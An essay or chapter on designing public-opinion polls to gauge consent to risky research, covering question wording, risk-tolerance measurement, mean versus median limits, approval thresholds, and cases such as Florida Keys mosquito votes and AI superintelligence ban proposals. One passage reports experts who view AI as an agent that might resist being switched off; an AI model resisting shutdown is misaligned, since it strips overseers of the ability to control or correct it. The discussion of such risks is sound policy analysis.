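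> A US company wants to train an AI system that would outperform the best human experts at nearly all mental tasks, including designing new AI. The company expects it to speed up medical research. Experts disagree about whether people could keep such a system under control. Some think a disaster that kills most of humanity is very unlikely, and others think the chance is more than one in ten. If the government refuses permission, the company will keep offering its current systems, and developers in other countries may still build a similar one.
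>
> Should the government allow this project to start, or not allow it?
>
> - Allow it to start now
> - Allow it only if independent inspectors first confirm that staff can shut the system down at any time
> - Do not allow it
> - I don't know enough to say
> - I have no preference

"Advanced AI" could mean anything from a better chatbot to superintelligence, so the second version says what the company wants to build. It drops "responsible", which assumes that the company deserves trust, and gives the main danger alongside the hoped-for benefit. It replaces "do you agree" with a choice between allowing and not allowing, because many people agree with whatever they read, and it avoids "forbid" because others dislike the word. It also tells respondents what will happen if they refuse.

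The inspection replaces "proven safe" with a condition that somebody could check. A real poll would also name the inspectors and describe the test. People who choose this answer have agreed only to a project that passes, so organisers should not count them as accepting the project in its current form. The last two answers separate people who lack information from those who are indifferent, which RAND's "none of the above" could not do. Organisers should not count either group as a yes.

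The better question still needs testing. The sentence about developers in other countries is probably true, but it is also a common argument for going ahead. Organisers could show it to a random half of 2,000 respondents, and reverse the order of the answers for half of each group. Suppose 52 percent of those who read the sentence would allow the project immediately, compared with 44 percent of those who did not. The eight-point difference would be well outside its 4.4-point margin of error, and the organisers would have to report both figures instead of announcing that a majority had agreed.

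## Asking how much risk people would accept

Someone who votes against a project with a one-in-ten chance of disaster might vote for it if the chance were one in a million, so a yes or no answer applies only to the risk described in the question. Whether people accept a risk depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what they get in return. They might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that two laboratory workers fall ill but not the same chance of a pandemic. They might also accept either risk for a new vaccine but not for a journal article.

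Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person would accept for a stated benefit. Organisers who knew the public's tolerance could compare it with the estimated risk of a project. A survey question about risk tolerance has to give a period as well as a probability, because small annual risks accumulate. If 20 laboratories each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic over 50 years would be 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 percent.

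### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk people would accept from the risks they already tolerated. Starr assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between risk and benefit through trial, error and correction. If so, researchers can infer people's preferences from accident records without asking them.

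Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, such as food preservatives.

Starr's exact numbers did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed his data in *Revealed Preferences*. Starr had treated miners' entire wage as compensation for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the ordinary work, the cubic relationship between risk and benefit became roughly linear. For other voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary risks the power was about six, but they fitted that curve to only three data points, after dropping a fourth to which Starr had assigned no benefit.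 The voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, so there was no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

Economists still infer tolerance for risk from wages. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* describes studies, most prominently by W. Kip Viscusi, in which American workers earned about $61 more per year for facing an additional one-in-100,000 risk of death. Multiplying $61 by 100,000 gives $6.1 million per life, and US agencies have used such figures to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. But these workers are paid for the risk and can look for another job, whereas people living near a virus laboratory usually receive nothing and would find it expensive to move.

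Behaviour is even weaker evidence about imposed risks. People who breathe polluted air may have no way to avoid it, so breathing it does not show that they accept the risk. There is also no behaviour to study for a technology that does not exist yet.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable. Participants generally considered current risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. Their judgments of current risk had little relation to their judgments of benefit. But they would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, so Starr was right about the direction of that relationship.

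Seventy-six civic activists can't represent a country, but Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that later studies found much the same. They also found that experts and laypeople mean different things by "risk". Experts' ratings closely follow expected deaths per year. Laypeople can estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of risk also reflect whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. A pollster who asks only about "risk" therefore won't know which of these people had in mind.

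The number of deaths alone is also a poor guide to how society will respond to an accident. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, yet it changed the whole industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treat an accident as information about what else might go wrong. A small leak from a virus laboratory could similarly reduce tolerance for all such work.

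### Why people judge imposed risks differently

A skier chooses the slope, controls the speed, can stop at any time, and gets the enjoyment. Someone exposed to an escaped virus has none of these advantages. Starr thought people accept more risk in cases like skiing mainly because they choose it, but Slovic and colleagues found that familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe matter too. These factors are hard to separate because people tend to rate the hazards they choose as familiar and controllable.

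People's views on self-driving cars suggest that control matters to them even when the danger is the same. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews research in which people would accept automated cars only if the cars were substantially safer than human drivers. One reason may be that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that matches the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves.

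That belief is often mistaken, but people are not wrong to object more strongly to an imposed risk than to one they chose. If people have a right not to be put in danger by others, as Hansson argues, then a person living near a laboratory has a complaint that a skier does not, even if their chances of dying are equal. This is another reason to doubt, as Wong does, that we can infer consent to a new technology from the risks people already live with.

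### Three ways to measure tolerance

The most direct method is to ask people what probability of harm they would accept. The pollster describes the project, its benefit and the possible harm, then shows a list of probabilities, perhaps from one in a billion to one in ten, along with "none" and "I don't know". Respondents choose the highest probability at which they would still let the project start. This is quick and gives each person's limit, but few people have thought about such a number. They may pick something near the middle of the list, so the range the pollster offers can influence the result.

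Health economists use the standard gamble to measure how patients value treatments. Respondents choose between a certain outcome, such as life as it is now, and a gamble, such as a much better life with a small chance of death. The interviewer raises the chance of death if the person accepts the gamble and lowers it if they refuse, until they find the two options equally attractive.

The result also shows how much the person values the better outcome. Suppose death has a value of 0 and life now a value of 1. If the person is indifferent when the chance of death is p, then

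(1 − p) × value of the better life = 1

and the better life is worth 1 / (1 − p). At p = 10 percent, it is worth 1.11, or 11 percent more than life now. At one in a million, it would be worth only a millionth more, which is hard to believe if the better life includes a cure for every disease. A person who gives that answer is probably not doing this calculation, and may simply think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

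The third method is a choice experiment, the kind of paired comparison that Lundgren and Tallberg used for AI rules. Respondents choose between projects, or choose neither, rather than stating a limit. The projects differ in the chance of harm, the number of people at risk and the size of the benefit. Suppose that halving the deaths from the next natural pandemic adds 8 points to a project's appeal, and each additional one-in-10,000 chance of causing a pandemic subtracts 2 points. The average respondent would then accept a risk of up to four in 10,000 for that benefit, if appeal falls at a constant rate as risk rises.

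Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how much they supported each proposal, so respondents could show that they disliked both. But the proposals did not state any probability of harm, so the survey can't measure risk tolerance. Regulators have used choice experiments to measure it. In 2015 the FDA cited a survey of obese patients' preferences between weight loss and surgical risks when it approved an implanted device. Each of those patients could decide whether to have the implant, but people who live near a laboratory can't individually decide whether its research goes ahead.

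### Voting on utopia or extinction

One website asks visitors to imagine a global vote on building artificial superintelligence, which will be built only if a majority votes yes. In this scenario, experts are confident that building it has a 90 percent chance of producing utopia and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. In the utopia, all diseases are cured, people live as long as they like and everyone is richer than today's richest person.

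This poll presents a gamble between fixed outcomes, and it improves on most polls on AI by stating the probability of harm. But it offers only one probability, 10 percent, so it can't show whether people who vote yes would accept a higher risk, or whether people who vote no would accept a lower one, such as 1 percent. It also leaves out every outcome between utopia and extinction, including the fairly likely one in which AI makes some people rich and others unemployed.

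As in many polls on AI, it is unclear what would happen if people said no. The experts' confidence is also unrealistic, since nobody knows the true odds. The page quotes well-known figures in AI who put the risk at around 10 to 20 percent, which may make a 10 percent risk seem normal. Because visitors choose whether to take part, the result cannot represent world opinion. The site could fix the first fault by randomly showing visitors different probabilities, but this would not fix the last.

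Even an economist who could put a value on utopia would have to make a contestable assumption to say how much risk to accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the choice of an imaginary planner who wants what is best for society. In its standard model, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing if θ is 1, but less than the last doubling if θ is above 1, so the total approaches a ceiling. Unlimited wealth then has limited value, while extinction destroys everything. With θ above 1, which the paper describes as realistic, the planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

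### What recent AI polls measured

In September 2026 it became widely known that AI researchers often put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traces this to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The following week, the research firm Public First polled Americans online for Politico.

*民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, describes a poll of Americans about AI. Forty-three percent would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI to make the systems safer, while 37 percent would take the risk so that the country could lead. Forty-eight percent supported pausing the development of more advanced systems, while 31 percent wanted it to continue because of the benefits.

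The question about falling behind is fairly close to a question about tolerance, since respondents had to weigh a risk against a benefit, but it does not specify how large the risk is. Seventeen percent of respondents thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46 percent thought the risk large or moderate, and the other 37 percent thought it small, denied it or could not answer. In principle, everyone willing to take the risk could have come from that 37 percent, so the published figures do not show that anyone would knowingly accept a large chance of extinction.

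Voters who don't rank AI as a top issue wouldn't necessarily accept its risks if someone asked for their permission. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter thought extinction likely without ranking AI as important. According to the headline, these people don't care. But they might have left AI off a list of two issues because they are struggling to pay rent, or because they think no politician can do anything about it. Some may also have made up an answer to an unfamiliar question.

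Neither poll asked people for the highest chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept. The survey by MacIntyre and colleagues on dangerous pathogen research recorded how high people thought the risk of an accident was, but not how much risk they would accept. These polls measured beliefs about risk, and people with the same beliefs can tolerate very different levels of it.

### Answers that ignore the numbers

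Including a probability in the question doesn't mean people will use it. In 2001 Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people about an imaginary chemical plant that might release a deadly gas. Different groups read that the chance of dying from it was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. The groups rated the plant about equally risky, although the largest chance was 100 times the smallest. If respondents to a consent poll do the same, their limit might be one in a thousand or one in a million depending on which number they saw.

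People can also ignore the size of the harm. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People may have pictured one bird covered in oil and said what they would pay to be rid of that image. Critics blamed the wording, because the question also described all three numbers as small percentages of the bird population. People could ignore the number of human deaths in the same way. A pollster would see this if about as many people accepted a chance of killing a million people as accepted the same chance of killing a thousand.

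The form of the number people are asked for also affects their answers. When Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked how many of every 100,000 people who catch influenza die from it, the average answer was 393. When they told another group that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and asked how many die, the average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. Organisers could exploit this by choosing whichever form makes a risk look smaller.

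In 2001 Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham found that people who saw a risk represented as a grid of dots gave answers that reflected its size much better than people who saw no picture. Using the same denominator throughout also helps, because "1,000 in a million" is easier to compare with "1 in a million" than "1 in 1,000" is. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people could tell small risks apart if they had detailed descriptions of familiar situations for comparison.

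Comparisons can mislead, however. An article on Econlib, an economics website, points out that each of us has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any given hour. This gives a sense of scale, but a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is much worse, even though each person's risk of dying is the same, because ordinary deaths happen one at a time and leave the rest of society intact.

### Standards borrowed from oil spills

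Economists faced similar problems after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. To calculate damages, they wanted to know how much an unspoilt coast was worth to people who would never visit it, and the only way to find out was to ask them. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) set up a panel to judge whether such surveys were reliable. The Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow led it, and its members included Howard Schuman, who had studied how people answer questions about obscure laws.

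The panel concluded in 1993 that a good survey could be reliable enough to be a starting point for a court, but it set demanding standards, most of which would also suit a survey of risk tolerance.

| The panel's standard | Equivalent for risky research |
|---|---|
| Use a random sample and, if possible, face-to-face interviews | The same |
| Ask for a vote on a stated price, not for the most people would pay | Ask for a vote on a project with a stated probability of harm |
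| Let people decline to vote | Offer "I don't know" |
| Ask why people voted as they did | Find out who rejects the risk and who disbelieves the figure |
| Remind people of alternatives and of other uses for their money | Mention safer ways to get the same benefit |
| Check that people understood | Ask which of two probabilities is larger |
| Show that answers respond to the scale of the damage | Show that fewer people accept a larger risk |
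| When in doubt, choose the design that gives a lower value | Choose the design that gives a lower tolerance |

The second standard counts against asking people for the highest probability of harm they would accept, since that resembles asking for the most they would pay. A pollster could instead divide 2,000 people at random into five groups of 400 and ask each group to vote on the same project with a different probability of harm. Each person would answer yes or no, and the five results would show how acceptance falls as the risk rises.

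This design also tests whether people are using the stated probability. If 60 percent accept the project at one in a million and 58 percent accept it at one in a thousand, they are probably reacting to the description rather than the risk. The margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about seven points. Showing everyone all five versions would be a weaker test, because people who see the probabilities side by side know they are supposed to give different answers.

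### How the choice of average can decide the matter

Even if a survey avoided all these problems and produced a reliable limit for every respondent, somebody would still have to combine the answers. In this invented example, people have stated the highest chance they would accept of a research programme causing a pandemic over its lifetime.

| Highest risk accepted | Share of people | Share who would accept a risk of this size |
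|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | Not applicable |
| One in a million | 20% | 75% |
| One in 10,000 | 20% | 55% |
| One in 100 | 20% | 35% |
| One in 10 | 15% | 15% |

The median is the answer of the person in the middle when everyone is lined up from most to least cautious. The first 45 percent would accept a risk of at most one in a million. The next 20 percent, which includes the middle person, would accept one in 10,000, so that is the median.

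The mean is the sum of each limit multiplied by the share of people who gave it:

0.20 × 0.000001 + 0.20 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.017

The mean limit is about 1.7 percent, or 170 times the median. Only the 15 percent of respondents whose limit is one in ten would accept a risk that high, and their answers account for nearly nine-tenths of the mean. If they had said one in five instead, the mean would rise to 3.2 percent and the median would not change.

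If the programme's real risk were one in 1,000, it would be well within the mean limit but ten times the median, and only 35 percent of people would accept it. Charo's proposal to average people's tolerance levels could therefore lead to the same project being approved or rejected, depending on whether the average is the mean or the median.

The median is the better choice for a consent poll, because more than half the public would accept a risk of that size and a few extreme answers don't change it. Using it still overrides the 45 percent whose limit is lower. Getting three-quarters of the public to agree would require a limit of one in a million, and no risk above zero would get 80 percent to agree. The people who said "none" also need a follow-up question, because some may want no risk whatever the benefit, while others may doubt the benefit or distrust whoever calculated the risk.

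### When experts disagree about the probability

A limit of one in 10,000 is useful only if someone can tell whether a project exceeds it. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on highly transmissible influenza in one laboratory had between a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose own experiments were at the centre of the dispute, replied that this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. If the limits in the example applied to one year's work, at most 55 percent of people would accept it under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and 75 percent under Fouchier's.

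Expert estimates of the risk from AI span nearly the full range of possibility. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that might resist. The least worried were the least familiar with AI safety research. Only about one in ten of those Field contacted took part, so the sizes of the groups may not be typical, but the result suggests that the disagreement is not random error that averaging would cancel out.

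In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave a mean probability of 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if development continued as usual. The interval describes uncertainty about the average expert opinion, so it could be narrow even if the experts disagreed widely, and the true risk might be well outside it.

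Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the public would accept at most a one in 10,000 risk of an AI catastrophe, and officials are unsure whether to believe experts who put the risk at 5 percent or experts who put it at zero. The combined risk is 5 percent multiplied by the chance that the worried experts are right. Officials would have to be at least 99.8 percent sure that the sceptics are right to meet the public's limit, and nobody has evidence that strong. If the limit were 1.7 percent, the mean in the example, they would need to be only about 66 percent sure, so the choice of average could matter more here than anything the experts discover.

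The people who estimate the risk may have a stake in the answer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how to set limits on AI risk. On a scale from −2 to 2, they agreed strongly, at 1.54, that conflicts of interest can influence the process. They rated input from the public at 0.66, which is still positive but the lowest of six possible sources. In a separate public consultation, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

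Other industries do use very small limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the American standard that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Aircraft engineers can test parts and learn from millions of flights, but nobody can run enough superintelligence projects to measure how often they go wrong.

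When a risk estimate comes from a model instead of a record of past events, a mistake in the model may be more likely than the disaster. The physicist John Holdren made this objection to calculations of nuclear accidents in 1976. Suppose scientists calculate a one-in-a-million risk, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they have missed something and the real risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million. In the example, a project that 75 percent of people would accept at the calculated risk would lose the support of the 20 percent whose limit is one in a million.

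Respondents should hear about this uncertainty before they vote. Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 using bets on urns of coloured balls. They might accept a definite one-in-10,000 risk but refuse one that experts place anywhere between one in a million and one in 100. Organisers could show half the sample the single figure and the other half the range. If fewer people accept the project when they see the range, organisers should report that lower level of support, because the range describes the risk people would be taking.

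## Turning a poll result into a decision

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence. The signatories would lift the ban only once there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable. FLI did not define "buy-in" in the Statement or its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). It gave no percentage or procedure and did not say whether it meant the American public or the world's.

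FLI cited a poll as evidence that buy-in was missing, so presumably a later poll could show that it had arrived. Its leaders' use of the poll shows why the details matter. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director, complained that no AI developer had asked humanity for permission, and added, "We did – and they think it’s unacceptable," but FLI had asked only 2,000 Americans. Max Tegmark, the president, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5 percent had supported unregulated development, so the 95 percent seems to include everyone who gave any other answer. A company that wanted the ban lifted could interpret a poll just as loosely in its own favor.

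The Statement's critics mostly objected to the ban rather than the missing measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, collected their objections in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, writing as thezvi. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

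Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of calling for a ban without a detailed plan, but it is less useful for deciding when to lift one. Some day a company will claim that it has public buy-in, and somebody will have to decide whether that is true. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled hearing there that the company needed "to sell the public on AGI" (AI that can do most of what people can), or people would not let it build the technology. Making buy-in a condition for lifting a ban gives companies another reason to try to win the public over.

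One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from the printing press to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Probably none did in advance. People accepted cars by buying them, and changed the rules as deaths rose. But nobody could correct the rules after a disaster that killed everyone, so the history of cars is a weak argument against asking the public first.

Other fields have adopted equally vague conditions. Scientists and ethicists widely agree that nobody should edit the genes of future children without "broad societal consensus", and the Center for Genetics and Society's *How Can We Assess Public Opinion?* asks how anyone would know when such a consensus existed.

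### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future," Sanders said in his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no test of what those people want.

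The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would submit their plans before development and get final approval before release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Experts would advise the department, but nobody would have to consult the public at any stage.

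An earlier Sanders bill, on data centres, came slightly closer. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the bill's findings quote the Statement's condition of public buy-in. But the moratorium would last until Congress passed a law expressly ending it, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Letting Congress speak for the public is a respectable choice, but it differs from using a poll and gives people outside the United States no voice.

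The superintelligence bill also shows why a decision rule has to define what people are approving or refusing. The bill would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can already do this. Someone who tells a pollster they support a ban on superintelligence may not want to outlaw models that people already use.

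### What to settle before the first interview

Whoever has the power to stop the project should commission the poll, rather than the team that wants to run the project. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, which studies gene drives, surveyed 3,823 Australians about using them against invasive pests. Respondents watched an animation explaining the technology, and 89 percent then supported developing it, with varying enthusiasm. When asked whether the animation was biased in favour of gene drives, respondents on average thought it was, with a score of 3.78 out of 5. CSIRO deserves credit for asking and for publishing the answer, as the Center for Genetics and Society acknowledges, but the perceived bias makes the 89 percent hard to rely on. A regulator could charge the project a fee and hire the pollster itself.

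The next choice is whether the result is binding. A binding poll gives respondents a reason to take the question seriously, but it hands the decision to a sample of people whom nobody elected or can vote out. An advisory poll lets officials ignore any answer they dislike. One compromise is to require officials to follow the result or publish their reasons for departing from it. Another is to make a refusal binding but have an approval only send the project on to the regulator. This fits the evidence, since polls are better at showing refusal than at giving permission. It also prevents a popular but badly designed experiment from skipping its safety review.

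Approval should also expire, because opinions change. Gallup has asked Americans since the early 2000s which practices they find morally acceptable. Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose from 38 percent in 2002 to 71 percent in 2022, or about 1.7 points a year, while acceptance of cloning animals rose from 29 to 38 percent. So on some subjects, a poll result could be off by five points within three years. An approval might reasonably last two years, and end sooner if the design or site changes or new evidence raises the estimated risk. A refusal should last as long as an approval would have, so that the organisers can't ask again the next month.

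### Half, two-thirds, or the people most exposed

A simple majority is the natural starting point. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Treating the options alike makes sense when refusing is also dangerous. If a cooling experiment might prevent famines, there is no obvious reason why opponents should need fewer votes to block it than supporters need to approve it.

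The case for a supermajority is that some mistakes are permanent. If the public wrongly refuses a virus experiment, scientists can usually run it later, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world. A higher threshold also leaves room for errors in the poll and for people who change their minds. The drawback is that under a two-thirds rule, slightly more than a third of the public can block a project that everyone else wants, including one that would have saved lives. A supermajority is therefore easiest to justify where the damage would be irreversible and waiting would do little harm.

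Neither rule protects a small group that bears most of the risk. Even a 90 percent threshold can be met without a single vote from a town that holds 5 percent of the population. Requiring separate approval from the people most exposed would protect them, and it forces the organisers to offer them something. A town with a veto may still accept a project. Finland gives municipalities a veto over nuclear facilities, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had reactors and the tax revenue from them, voted to accept a permanent store for spent nuclear fuel. But separate approval can't work for a project that exposes the whole world equally, because there is no smaller group to ask.

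Regulators of emergency medical trials have never set an approval level. For research with a small chance of a very large disaster, a reasonable rule would require at least 60 percent approval overall and majority approval in the most exposed group, where one exists. The 60 percent figure has no mathematical basis, and a country could defend 55 or 67, but choosing the threshold after the results are in would be much harder to defend.

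### When 64 percent is enough

Suppose a regulator polls 1,500 people about an experiment and 64 percent approve. The pollster has had to weight the answers, which inflates the variance by half. The margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(1.5 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,500) = 0.030

so the interval runs from about 61 to 67 percent. If the rule requires the whole interval to lie above the threshold, the project passes a 60 percent rule. It does not pass a two-thirds rule. The interval just reaches 66.7 percent, so support might be that high, but the poll has not established it.

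The regulator has also put a second wording to another 1,500 people, and 57 percent of them approve.

| Required support | Result needed for the interval to clear it | First wording (64%) | Second wording (57%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | About 53% | Passes | Passes |
| 60 percent | About 63% | Passes | Fails |
| Two-thirds | About 70% | Fails | Fails |

The seven-point gap is larger than its 4.3-point margin of error, so sampling error probably doesn't explain it. Pooling the two groups gives 60.5 percent, with an interval from about 58 to 63 percent, so the pooled result doesn't clear 60 either. If the regulator planned to require both wordings to pass, the answer is no. If it had set no rule in advance, supporters would cite the first wording and opponents the second.

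Requiring the whole interval to be above the threshold puts the burden of proof on the project. Someone who thought wrongly refusing a project was more dangerous than wrongly approving it could instead stop the project only if the whole interval was below the threshold. The second wording would then barely pass the 60 percent rule, because its interval ends at 60.1. A rule is therefore incomplete if organisers announce a threshold without saying how they will treat the margin of error.

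### Two mosquito votes in the Florida Keys

The British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small community in the Florida Keys. The males would mate with wild females of the species that spreads Zika and dengue, and pass on a gene that kills the offspring. Oxitec had worked with local officials for five years, and the FDA approved the trial in August 2016. Many residents objected, so the local mosquito control district then put two nonbinding questions to voters, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes*.

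Voters in Key Haven had to say whether they favoured an "effectiveness trial" there "to suppress an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases". ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* gives the full text of the question, which was similar to the one for the whole of Monroe County. The wording mentions the benefit but none of the possible harms. WLRN (2016) reported that supporters of the trial also put up signs and posted leaflets around the islands.

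About 58 percent of the county's voters said yes, and 65 percent of Key Haven's said no. Since the wording leaned towards approval, Key Haven's refusal is stronger evidence than the county's approval. Most of the county voters who approved would also not be living next to the trial.

A majority of the elected mosquito board had promised to respect the will of the voters, according to Cayman Compass, but nobody had specified which voters. A simple majority of county voters approved the trial, but either a two-thirds rule or a rule requiring Key Haven's separate agreement would have stopped it. KFF Health News' *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Split A Straw-Poll Vote In The Florida Keys* (2016) reported that Phil Goodman, the board's chairman, thought Key Haven had received bad information about safety and expected to find another site in the county. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes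 Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reported that the board then approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two.

In effect, the board gave Key Haven a veto over the site and the county a say over the project. That was a sensible way to read two conflicting votes, but it would have been better to announce it before the voting. The delay also caused a problem, because Oxitec replaced the insect with a newer version before the first releases, which came only in 2021 on other islands in the county. The district held no new referendum, so it was relying on a nearly five-year-old vote about the earlier version.

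### Canada's forums on animal transplants

A patient who receives a pig's kidney might also receive a pig virus, which could then spread to people who never agreed to the operation. In 2001 the Canadian Public Health Association, with government funding, asked Canadians whether the country should proceed with animal-to-human transplants and, if so, under what conditions. It held six regional forums, where just over 100 citizens in total heard from experts before answering, and surveyed the wider public by telephone.

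After deliberating, about 53 percent of the forum members opposed going ahead. The telephone survey found more support. The association sided with the forums because it considered their members better informed, and it recommended that Canada not proceed with human trials until several critical issues were resolved. The government never passed a ban, but it approved no such trials in the years that followed.

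Even if the forum members had been chosen at random, a group of that size would have a margin of error of nearly ten points, so 53 percent does not establish that informed Canadians were against the transplants, and it comes nowhere near establishing that they were in favour. The result is enough to stop the project if supporters have to prove that the public approves, but not if opponents have to prove that it refuses. The association's advice was reasonable for a risk that could spread from patients to everyone else, but it depended on which side had to prove its case as much as on the poll result.

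### The balloon that never flew

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have released at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measured how the particles behaved. That much dust could not have changed the climate. The team planned a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything.

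Nobody had polled the Swedes or the Sámi, the Indigenous people of the region. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries, and several Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee and asked it to stop the flight. They complained that the team had made an agreement with the Swedish Space Corporation without talking to the Sámi or the Swedish public. They also thought the technology was too dangerous to develop. In March the committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the space corporation pulled out. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

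A poll on the flight's safety would not have addressed the objectors' concern, which was where the research would lead. The Saami Council's letter was a good reason to stop and consult, and a representative institution can speak for a small people in a way a handful of survey respondents cannot. But the letter did not show how many Sámi or other Swedes agreed, and the episode ended without anyone finding out. The committee had influence because Harvard had set it up beforehand to judge whether the experiment should proceed. But it had no rule for how much support was enough, so the researchers could not have known how much they needed.

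### Binding votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Political Wire reported that CNBC counted measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are binding, unlike those in the Florida Keys. But voters were deciding on construction, and opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B. Someone who wants cheaper electricity may have no objection to superintelligence, and even people who fear it may be happy to have a data centre nearby if it only stores photographs. The measures show that the public can stop physical projects near home, but not that it has refused the research. A company that cannot build in one county can train the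 same model in another.

### Rigging the answer without faking any data

The crudest way to misuse a poll is to repeat it until it gives the result the organiser wants. Suppose true support is 58 percent and a project needs a poll showing at least 60. With 1,500 respondents and the same weighting as before, each poll has about a 10 percent chance of reaching 60. The chance of at least one success is 41 percent with five polls and 65 percent with ten. If the rule requires the whole confidence interval to be above 60 percent, a poll must show about 63 percent support, and the chance of at least one success in ten polls falls below 1 percent.

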